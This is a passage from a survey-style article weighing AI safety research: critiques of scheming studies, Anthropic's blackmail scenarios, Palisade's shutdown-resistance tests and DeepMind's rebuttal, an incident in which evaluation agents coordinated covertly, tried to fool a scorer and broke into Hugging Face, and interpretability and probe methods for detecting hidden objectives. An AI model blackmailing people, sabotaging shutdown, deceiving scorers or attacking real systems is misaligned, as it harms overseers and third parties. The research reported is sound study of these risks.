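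"Lessons from a Chimp: AI 'Scheming' and the Quest for Ape Language" compares the work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, which thrilled scientists and journalists. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and counted every sign made by his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and only repeated a demand for an orange. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

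Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming also relies on anecdotes. In one often-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and lied to him to get past a test meant to keep out bots. Fewer people mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main studies they reviewed had been peer reviewed.

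The critics also argue that the studies have too few control conditions, and that a model that behaves imperfectly may just have made a mistake. They accept that o3 cheated at chess in one experiment, where it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but object that the researchers also counted merely unexpected moves as hacks. In another study, researchers told models to give wrong answers, and the critics say the models that did so were simply following instructions.

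Summerfield and colleagues also argue that, without a theory of what separates scheming from a confused attempt to follow instructions, the apparent threat may come entirely from the test's story. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, may waver between the two without alarming anyone. If the conflict is between finishing a task and shutting down, researchers may cite the same wavering as evidence of a threat to humanity. Summerfield and colleagues make the same argument about a scenario in which a model blackmails an employee.

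Finally, Summerfield and colleagues object to language that attributes mental states to models. Apollo wrote in its 2024 study that models "understand that they are scheming". The critics reply that a model can play many roles, and that an actor who plays a gangster convincingly does not want to hurt anyone.

### Replies and later studies

Supporters of the research accept much of this, but say that the need for controls depends on the claim. Researchers need controls to show that a model is prone to scheme, but one genuine violation is enough to disprove a company's claim that its model always follows the rules. Summerfield and colleagues anticipate this defence of anecdotes and reply that one bad line call doesn't show that a tennis player is a cheat. Both sides have a point, because a single case can disprove a guarantee without establishing a tendency. The title and abstract of the 2024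 study suggested a tendency more strongly than its tests could support.

The critique overstates its argument about language. Deceiving someone means making them believe something you think is false, so it is hard to define deception without mentioning beliefs. The actor comparison is also not very reassuring, because people who use a model deal with the character it is playing, and a dishonest character can do harm if it has access to real systems.

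Apollo's later studies are much stronger on rates and controls. The 2025 study compared the same models before and after training, across far too many scenarios to dismiss as a few anecdotes. In the test where Astra falsified data labels, Apollo added 20,000 control runs whose prompts explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. At Astra's usual rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained false labels, but none did.

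The experiment with edited chains of thought answers another complaint, from Summerfield and colleagues, that researchers credited models with knowing they were being tested when the models had only sorted transcripts into tests and real conversations. The experiment showed that written remarks about being tested affect what a model does next, whether or not the model "knows" anything.

Other researchers now routinely measure whether models are aware of being tested. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) calls this awareness a "standing confounder" for tests of scheming and compares models trained to scheme with an untrained model and a control. An automated judge found signs of awareness in 6–23% of episodes for the untrained model and the control, and in 0–1% for the trained schemers. Awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the schemers' behaviour, at least as far as their written reasoning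 shows.

Covert actions in a scenario of five to ten steps are a clearer target than "scheming", but the theoretical objection is still open because nobody has shown that these actions predict whether a model will pursue a hidden aim over months. Many of the scenarios are also still contrived, and the smaller improvement on realistic ChatGPT conversations is a reason to take that complaint seriously.

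Independent checking is rare as well. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie (2026) found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. He assessed the papers alone, and the sample was so small that the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%. The 2025 study would be unusually hard to replicate, because OpenAI gave Apollo access to the hidden chains of thought only for the length of the project. Terrace could overturn the ape research because he had recordings of Nim to review, whereas outside researchers have only selected transcripts of o3.

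## Simulated scenarios in which models blackmail or resist shutdown

The complaint that a test's fictional scenario creates the threat applies most directly to an experiment Anthropic published in 2025. Researchers there gave models an invented office job and an executive's secret, and the models used the secret for blackmail. At about the same time, Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged attempts to switch them off. Both experiments are behavioural evaluations, like Apollo's tests for scheming, and both received news coverage well outside the field.

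### An affair and a deadline

An early version of the blackmail test appeared in the system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic placed the model in a fictional company and let it read the internal emails. The model learned from the emails that a newer AI system was about to replace it, and that the engineer behind the decision was having an extramarital affair. The testers also prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its situation.

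A month later Anthropic published a larger study with University College London, the Canadian institute Mila and a research training programme. Anthropic called the behaviour "agentic misalignment" and tested 16 models from several developers. Each model had a mission, faced a threat to that mission, and could remove the threat by blackmailing a colleague. All 16 did so at least some of the time, according to *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*. A commentary by the legal research institute LawAI compares five leading models from five companies, which chose blackmail in 79% to 96% of runs.

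In one run, Claude wrote to an executive called Kyle and gave him seven minutes to respond. It hinted at the affair without openly threatening him, so that it could later deny blackmail. According to Newstex's *AI models resort to blackmail when threatened*, Anthropic had deliberately closed off the easier ways out so that all the misbehaviour would take one form, which the researchers could count and compare across models. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers acknowledged that they had forced a choice between failure and harm, and that real jobs usually offer an AI system more options.

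A more extreme version put the executive's life in danger and let the model cancel the alert that would bring help. Anthropic ran it 100 times per model. To rule out models that were merely bad at handling alerts, it excluded any that cancelled more than 1% of them in a control version, where the model had no reason to let the executive die. According to Willison, only three of the remaining models cancelled the alert in fewer than half of their runs: Claude Sonnet 4 (22%), GPT-4.5 Preview (7%) and Claude Sonnet 3.7 (0%).

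### Survival or the mission

Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even though they had no conflict with the company over goals. This hinted at a self-preservation motive, but models also betrayed their employer when they were not under threat. In another of the study's scenarios, the model had a mission such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and its employer then changed direction. When an apparent competitor asked for confidential plans, some models leaked them, although, as LawAI stresses, nobody was threatening to replace the model.

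Anthropic also added explicit rules against harmful conduct, but the blackmail continued. This makes it harder to argue that the models didn't know what their employer would want.

Anthropic then compared runs according to whether the model had written that its situation was real or that it was in a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often in the runs where it wrote that the situation was real. This may mean that the overall rate understates what the model would do outside a test, but the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote, so something else could have caused both the remark and the behaviour. For instance, a model already inclined to blackmail may be less likely to remark that the scenario is a test. Apollo's later experiment, in which researchers edited such remarks, is better evidence that evaluation awareness changes behaviour.

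### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade used a much simpler scenario, in which a model worked through a series of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it received a message that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. OpenAI's o3 often resisted, for example by editing the shutdown script.

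*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes how Palisade tested increasingly firm instructions to allow shutdown. The gentlest wording was "please allow yourself to be shut down", and the firmest gave this "priority over literally any other instruction". Firmer wording mostly reduced resistance, but o3 still sabotaged some shutdowns. The resistance of xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93% to 97% with stricter prompting, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Palisade considered survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions as explanations, but thought they could not account for all of the resistance.

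The headlines mostly left out the models that complied. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes that most of the results for twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

### Testing a rival explanation

Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the model was confused about its instructions rather than trying to survive. The user had asked it to finish the maths and also to let itself be shut down, and it may not have known which request took priority.

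The two explanations make different predictions. A model with a strong wish to survive should still resist when the user makes the priority clear, and should resist harder if it faces permanent deletion. It should also resist after it has finished its work. A model that was only confused about its priorities should comply in all three cases. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports what Gemini 2.5 Pro did in 1,000 runs of each version:

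| Version of the test | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Warned in advance and told to comply | 84% |
| Told that shutdown comes before every other instruction | 100% |
| Same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, shutdown only after the work is done | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. These are strong results, though no resistance in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true resistance rate of up to about 0.3%.

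The 7% figure makes the result look worse than it was. Google DeepMind counted anything except immediately running the command as a failure, including saving answers or submitting them early, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Gemini sometimes did nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. The clearer prompt therefore also included an instruction to keep running the command, so the rise from 84% to 100% came from two changes made together, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

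Gemini's chain of thought supports the idea that the model was confused. In a third of the failures under the original instructions, the chain of thought raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The share was 89% among failures despite the advance warning.

Palisade's clearest wording had not eliminated resistance, so Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts in its own version of the test. They worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. Small differences in wording evidently matter a lot, and a company can't expect every customer to find the right wording. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, which describes a one-week replication, concludes that apparent alignment failures can have mundane causes. It leaves open whether resistance would return under more pressure.

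A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that the analysis missed the point. The commenter said the worry is that an agent can't finish a task once someone switches it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, and that hardly anyone had claimed models love being alive. A clear instruction fixes this one case, the commenter argued, but nobody can list every harmful shortcut in advance. One of the researchers replied that the results fitted a narrow version of this reasoning, in which the model resists only because shutdown would stop its current task. The researcher said the results were no longer evidence of a general tendency to avoid shutdown, though they did not rule one out.

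The researcher is right about what the experiment can prove, but the commenter is right that the narrow version could still do harm. Google DeepMind regards the results as evidence of accident risk, where ambiguous instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will do so when the result would be an existential catastrophe. Palisade's tests support the first claim, but the second requires many more assumptions.

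Competing instructions less easily explain the results of a 2026 study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, which tested whether models would protect other models from being shut down. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of good relations with the other model, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). A Google DeepMind team had found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal, and that companies almost never write prompts that do. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz researchers said they had not used that language, but the friendly history they gave the model still supplied a motive to protect its peer.

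### From one story to hundreds

The result of a single scenario may depend on one odd sentence in the prompt. Anthropic's Petri, the simulation tool that AISI later used on GPT-6 Astra, makes it easy to try many scenarios. A researcher describes a situation in plain language. An "auditor" model then simulates the users and tools and talks to the model under test over many turns, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for misbehaviour. Anthropic says that testing an idea this way takes only minutes of hands-on work.

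For the launch of Petri, its open-source tool for auditing AI safety, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 starting instructions each (*Petri*, 2025). The models sometimes deceived users, undermined oversight or helped with misuse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the lowest rates of problematic behaviour, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 were more deceptive, according to Holguin's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source AI safety audit tool* (2025). Some models also reported harmless actions as wrongdoing because the story made those actions sound sinister. This supports the critics, because it suggests that models sometimes respond more to the kind of story they are in than to the facts.

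Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January and made the simulations more realistic, so that fewer models would notice the test. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models tested with Petri, cover one behaviour in one set-up, so they can't be compared with the 2025 ranking, which covered many behaviours.

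Even with wider coverage, an AI judge can make the same mistake in thousands of transcripts. An Anthropic model also did very well on Anthropic's own test, though anyone can rerun it because the tool, Petri, is open source. Petri is now a collaboration between Meridian Labs and AISI's red team, according to *Automated alignment evaluations have a place*.

### The charge of staging

David Sacks, the White House adviser, called the blackmail study irresponsible. He said the researchers had to "iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get a headline, according to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. He argued that blackmail was "the only logical result" of the set-up and that the model was therefore following instructions, not scheming. He added that a year later nobody had seen the behaviour "in the wild".

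Others object mainly to the coverage. In *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, the technology journalist Benj Edwards (2025) called the scenarios highly contrived and the framing sensational. He thinks the stories present design flaws as deliberate cunning. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt (2026), who writes about how the media treat AI, makes a related complaint about a documentary film, arguing that presenting opposing views as equally valid gives baseless claims too much weight.

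A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team gave some support to the suspicion that the results were meant for an audience, telling the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers. The results had to be "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). An experiment can be sound even if its designers hoped for a striking result, but such designers are likely to choose the most dramatic scenario.

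Defenders reply that the study tested whether models could resort to blackmail under enough pressure, not how often they do. The Next Web (2026) accepts that the models were "set up" and says that the 96% figure is not a real-world rate, but adds that the study showed models could do it. Anthropic has said repeatedly that it has not seen such blackmail in actual use.

This reply does support the claim that the behaviour exists. If researchers really did try 200 prompts to find one that produced blackmail, the rate tells us very little about ordinary use, but the behaviour is still real. Sacks is also wrong that the set-up left only one logical result, because a model could always accept failure. Even the worst of the five models LawAI compared refrained from blackmail in 4% of runs. In the emergency scenario, Claude Sonnet 3.7 never cancelled the alert, while most of the other models did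 so in at least half of their runs, so the prompt alone can't have determined what happened.

Sacks's claim that nobody had seen the behaviour in the wild is harder to check, because people can suspect that incidents outside the laboratory were staged too. In February 2026 an AI agent reportedly published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code. The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI application really bully a human* (2026) asked whether people had told the agent to react angrily, and whether Shambaugh was part of an experiment. These questions were reasonable, since outsiders can't tell from a published post what instructions the agent had.

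### Hugging Face and the imaginary examiner

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 left a much fuller record. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The transcripts were so long that AI agents did most of the reading, and the investigators checked only a small number of excerpts. They traced the attack to a hacking test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of hidden data called a flag. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, which they had not intended.

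OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, supposedly isolated from each other. One of them, stuck on an impossible task, found that it could create folders in a shared software store and that other agents could read the folder names. It put a request for help in a folder name. About 1,200 agents eventually joined this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they spent the next few days trying to deceive it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags.

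The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other test runs there, or clues to how the scorer worked. One agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet, and later discovered how to make a Hugging Face server reveal its files by uploading a malicious dataset. About 700 agents joined the attack. The first reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said that the agents had wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 of the agents that took part, and 97 were interested in the scorer. Finding solutions or other agents' records was also a motive for 89, but the main motive for only about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

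### Whom the attack helps

The attack weakens the claim that dangerous behaviour appears only when researchers write a scenario to produce it. Nobody had set out to test whether the agents would attack a real company. The attack happened during an evaluation rather than in use by a customer, and it wasn't blackmail, so it doesn't contradict Sacks's narrow statement. But Hugging Face was a real victim, and in the same month agents in AISI's tests also acted against real people and organisations.

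The agents were instructed to use only the specified weakness, and they often wrote that what they were doing was out of scope, so ambiguous instructions do not explain their behaviour well either. One reasoned that it should continue because "task impossible, peers doing it". A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. None told a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered doing so.

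But the evidence also counts against a survival drive. Many of the group's experiments relied on agents that risked ending their own runs to gather information for the others. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Some volunteers thought they had little to lose because they had already been disqualified, but an agent that valued its own continuation above all else would presumably still have refused.

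At least 96 transcripts contained faked command results, all of them small and obvious tests of a method for fooling the scorer. Attempts to mislead humans were rare and fairly weak, such as a harmless description attached to malicious code. This supports the view that the models were cheating at a task and had no larger aim, such as plotting against people. The agents still broke into Hugging Face's systems, which is a concern for the company whatever their motive.

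Sceptics can fairly point out that the conditions were unusual. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, switched off the filters that block cyber-attacks and given many of them impossible tasks. About 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype not intended for release. That model may also have learned in training to cooperate with other agents, and so have treated requests on the message board as instructions. We can't infer from the incident how often a released model would act similarly in ordinary work.

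The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates in scope and could redact the report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, even though Sol had taken part in the attack, and found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, an online posting of the report, complained that OpenAI had narrowed and controlled the inquiry too much for it to be called independent.

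The investigators also could not change one condition and run the agents again, as Google DeepMind had done with the shutdown test. They therefore could not check whether agents would still attack anyone if they had only solvable tasks, or an easy way to report an impossible one. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and says that its own researchers can't use it either. Sol, which ran the other 5% of the agents, is still available, so someone could at least try the experiment with that model.

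## Anthropic's interpretability research

Anthropic's interpretability researchers try to check an AI model's reasons as well as its outputs. They work mainly in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour in terms of the computations inside it. Hacking tests, staged scenarios and incident reviews rely on what a model does or writes. Either can mislead, because a model may behave well only when it notices it is being tested, and its chain of thought may leave out what drove its answer.

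Developers need such research because nobody writes a model's rules by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model works, and developers can't simply read off why those values work. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who began this work at Google, likes to say that AI systems are grown more than they are built. Amodei argued in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that looking for deceit in a model's behaviour is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists, because the answers may be informative but can't be relied on.

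### From neurons to features

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token it processes. Each layer reads the list and adds to its values, and the model uses the final version to predict the next token. Researchers use the term "activations" for these numbers and for the outputs of the neurons that help compute them. Anyone who has the model can record all its activations, but their meaning is hard to work out.

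Researchers first tried to interpret neurons one at a time. This sometimes worked in image models, where they found neurons that responded to wheels and others that responded to whole cars. In language models, a few neurons had a clear meaning, but most responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas.

The usual explanation is superposition. A model represents many more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction, a particular pattern across many neurons. A 100-dimensional space has room for only 100 directions at right angles to each other, but many more that are nearly at right angles. The overlaps cause little interference when only a few concepts are active at once. But each neuron takes part in many concepts, so looking at one neuron alone reveals very little.

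A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes a list of activations, x, and rebuilds it from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The dictionary might have 32 times as many entries as x has numbers. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

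loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here z lists how strongly each dictionary entry is active, and the function f sets most of these strengths to zero. The autoencoder multiplies each direction in W_dec by its strength and adds the results to get x̂, its reconstruction of x. The loss is the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², plus a sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the strengths in z times a constant λ chosen by the researcher. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average loss over a large body of text.

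Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of entries at once, and they would be as jumbled as the neurons. Suppose it can rebuild x perfectly from two entries of strength 3, or with a squared error of 1 from a single entry of strength 4. The loss is 6λ with two entries and 1 + 4λ with one, so training favours the single entry whenever λ is above 0.5. Researchers hope that the penalty leads the autoencoder to find the directions the model uses, which they call features, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

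To find out what a feature means, researchers read the passages of text where it is most active, or have another AI model read them and label the feature. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, though Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

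### How Claude gets from Dallas to Austin

A list of features doesn't explain how a model uses them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They first built a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for Haiku's neurons. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes how they built it.

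For each prompt, the researchers calculated how much every active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They drew the result as an attribution graph, with features as the nodes and their effects on each other as the links. They then removed the parts that made little difference and manually grouped features with related meanings.

In one example, Haiku correctly completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked this out in two steps or memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated others that push the model to name a capital. Together these led to "Austin". The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both the two-step route and a shortcut.

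This graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers changed the activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This last test is the most convincing, because a memorised sentence about Dallas would not produce the capital of California.

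Another of their examples is closer to what a safety auditor would want. Haiku was asked to calculate the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot do, and multiply it by 5. The prompt included a claim that someone had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku's written working gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The attribution graph suggested that Haiku had instead worked backwards from the hint to find a number that gives 4 when multiplied by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written working changed to match. They admit that they had a clear guess about what they would find, which a real auditor often would not.

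Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The cases they published are successes, and even these show only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model does not reproduce Haiku exactly, and the graphs mark the difference with "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, so it couldn't explain why Haiku attended to the hint.

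### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025 Anthropic also tested whether investigators could find a problem in a model without knowing what the problem was. Some of its researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the AI systems that score a model's answers during training. They gave it documents about a fictional study of these flaws, which claimed, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to poems followed by a verse about the poem. They then trained it to act on some of the flaws, and it began to exploit others that were only described in the documents. They also trained it to hide its motive when asked.

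Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes. Three received the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which had neither, failed. According to a United Nations University account, sparse autoencoders were a key factor because they linked the model's odd behaviour to the documents about reward models.

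Auditing succeeded in the game, but it is less clear how much interpretability contributed. The winning teams had training data as well as weights, and the documents in that data about flaws in reward models are a strong clue on their own. Amodei claims only that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively.

Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model, knowing its objective. They found a feature for the flaws in reward models that was active in all 100 short conversations. When they removed the conversational format but kept the same sentences, it was active in only one. In one poem, suppressing this and related features cut the probability that the model would start an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. This is good evidence that the hidden objective caused the behaviour, which reading the training data could not have shown.

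Later attempts to automate the search were less successful. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game 13% of the time, or 42% when many agents pooled their findings. Anthropic then compared 13 sets of tools on a wider range of models with planted problems. The best tools overall used a second AI model to write varied prompts that might draw out the bad behaviour, without looking inside the model being tested. Interpretability tools helped mainly with the easier targets, and agents often failed to use accurate evidence from their tools.

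Models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from examples. The original auditing game used documents, so it was probably easier than finding an aim that arises by accident in ordinary training, since no document would describe such an aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so other researchers can now try their own tools on it.

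### Words the model does not say

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which takes a different approach. Instead of learning a dictionary of features, they start from the model's own vocabulary. For each token, they look for the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say it, either immediately or later. They call their tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and calculate it for each layer as follows:

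J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h stands for the activations at that layer and h_final for those at the last layer. The derivative measures how a small change in h would shift h_final. The effect in any single text might depend on details specific to that text, so the researchers average over many positions in 1,000 prompts. To read a layer, they multiply its activations by J and apply the model's usual final step, which turns activations into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens show what the model is ready to express in its output, even if it never appears there.

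In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, along with words like "thoughts" and "consciousness". These words seem to be part of how the model works, not just a commentary on it. When the researchers suppressed this part of the activations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

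In some safety tests of the model's conduct, the lens showed "leverage" or "manipulation" when nothing similar appeared in the model's output. Sometimes it showed "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised a test. When the researchers removed those representations, the model showed malicious tendencies that it had not shown before. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in another trained to write malicious code.

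The lens might therefore catch some of the runs that Apollo Research cannot count, in which a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. Gurnee and colleagues say the lens captures the model's workings only approximately, and each of its directions corresponds to a single token, so a plan that takes a whole sentence to describe might not show up clearly. The lens also produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers.

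The researchers also used their findings to train a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in conversations where nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Removing the new representations largely undid the improvement, so they evidently affected the model's behaviour. But if developers train models on what the lens shows, a model might learn to produce the right words there while its behaviour depends on something else. Rewarding a model for a good chain of thought carries the same risk.

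The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of how the human brain makes some information available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a response from two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say that Anthropic's report was still changing, partly because of their questions, while they corresponded with one of the researchers. This scrutiny is useful, although Anthropic chose the commentators and their expertise is in brains. The paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work doesn't settle the question.

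Anthropic has also used interpretability in the safety assessments it publishes in system cards. In 2025, its researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test and checked whether it then behaved worse. They used steering, a fairly basic method that adds a direction to the model's activations or subtracts one from them. Steering worked better than more complex methods, as Neel Nanda notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). Outsiders cannot repeat such a test without the model's weights, which companies rarely share, though the interpretability company Goodfire has worked inside OpenAI.

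### The argument from complexity

Some critics think the whole approach is a mistake. Hendrycks and Hiscott make the best-known case for this view in their 2025 AI Frontiers essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that an AI model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, in which huge numbers of weak connections produce behaviour that no single part explains. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracking every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons.

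Critics' best argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out some of what a leading model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model would hardly need to be so large. The explanation will tend to omit the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the cases in which a system fails dangerously.

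Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticise the field's record. One early method highlighted the parts of an image that had supposedly determined a model's answer, but the highlighted parts barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that one large model used for one task, and those components explained less of its performance when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on a decade of such work "roughly nonexistent". They prefer to study patterns across many neurons from the top down, an approach Hendrycks helped to develop.

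Lindsey and colleagues agree about the complexity, calling it their most consistent finding. They defend working from the bottom up because it can reveal mechanisms that nobody would have thought to look for. Once researchers have a specific hypothesis, simpler tools can often test it. They also see top-down methods as complementary to their own. The essay judges the record too harshly, since it doesn't mention the Dallas experiments, which Anthropic had published seven weeks earlier. But its argument about compression is a strong reason to doubt that anyone will ever produce a complete explanation of a large model that people can follow.

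The disagreement may have narrowed. The Jacobian lens reads patterns across a whole layer rather than tracing circuits neuron by neuron, which is much closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

### Google DeepMind changes course

The most damaging evidence against sparse autoencoders came from a Google DeepMind team that had invested heavily in them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test that compared the autoencoders with linear probes on a practical task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the model's activations and flags the request if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights using examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless.

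The team expected the autoencoders to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training examples. They therefore trained the detectors on some jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) and tested them on others. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters.

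The linear probes were almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector using one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probes on new kinds of prompt. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse when they used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the reconstruction seems to have lost information that mattered.

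The autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues in one way, by quickly exposing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on that kind of problem with simpler methods. The DeepMind team decided to give fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority, but still thought they could help to investigate puzzling behaviour, as in Anthropic's auditing game.

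Nanda, who leads the team, has since made its goals more modest. It no longer tries to reverse-engineer whole models, and works on safety-related tasks where it can measure progress with today's systems. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes". He wants developers to use several different methods that each add some confidence that a model is safe.

Probes work well and take little enough compute to run on every conversation, which makes them promising for monitoring. But they need labelled examples, which are easy to supply for harmful requests and very hard for a hidden aim that nobody has thought of. Autoencoders and attribution graphs don't need such examples, which is the strongest remaining argument for them. In the planted-problem comparison, however, varied prompts usually worked better, even when the agent did not know what to look for.

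### Sensible labels for random networks

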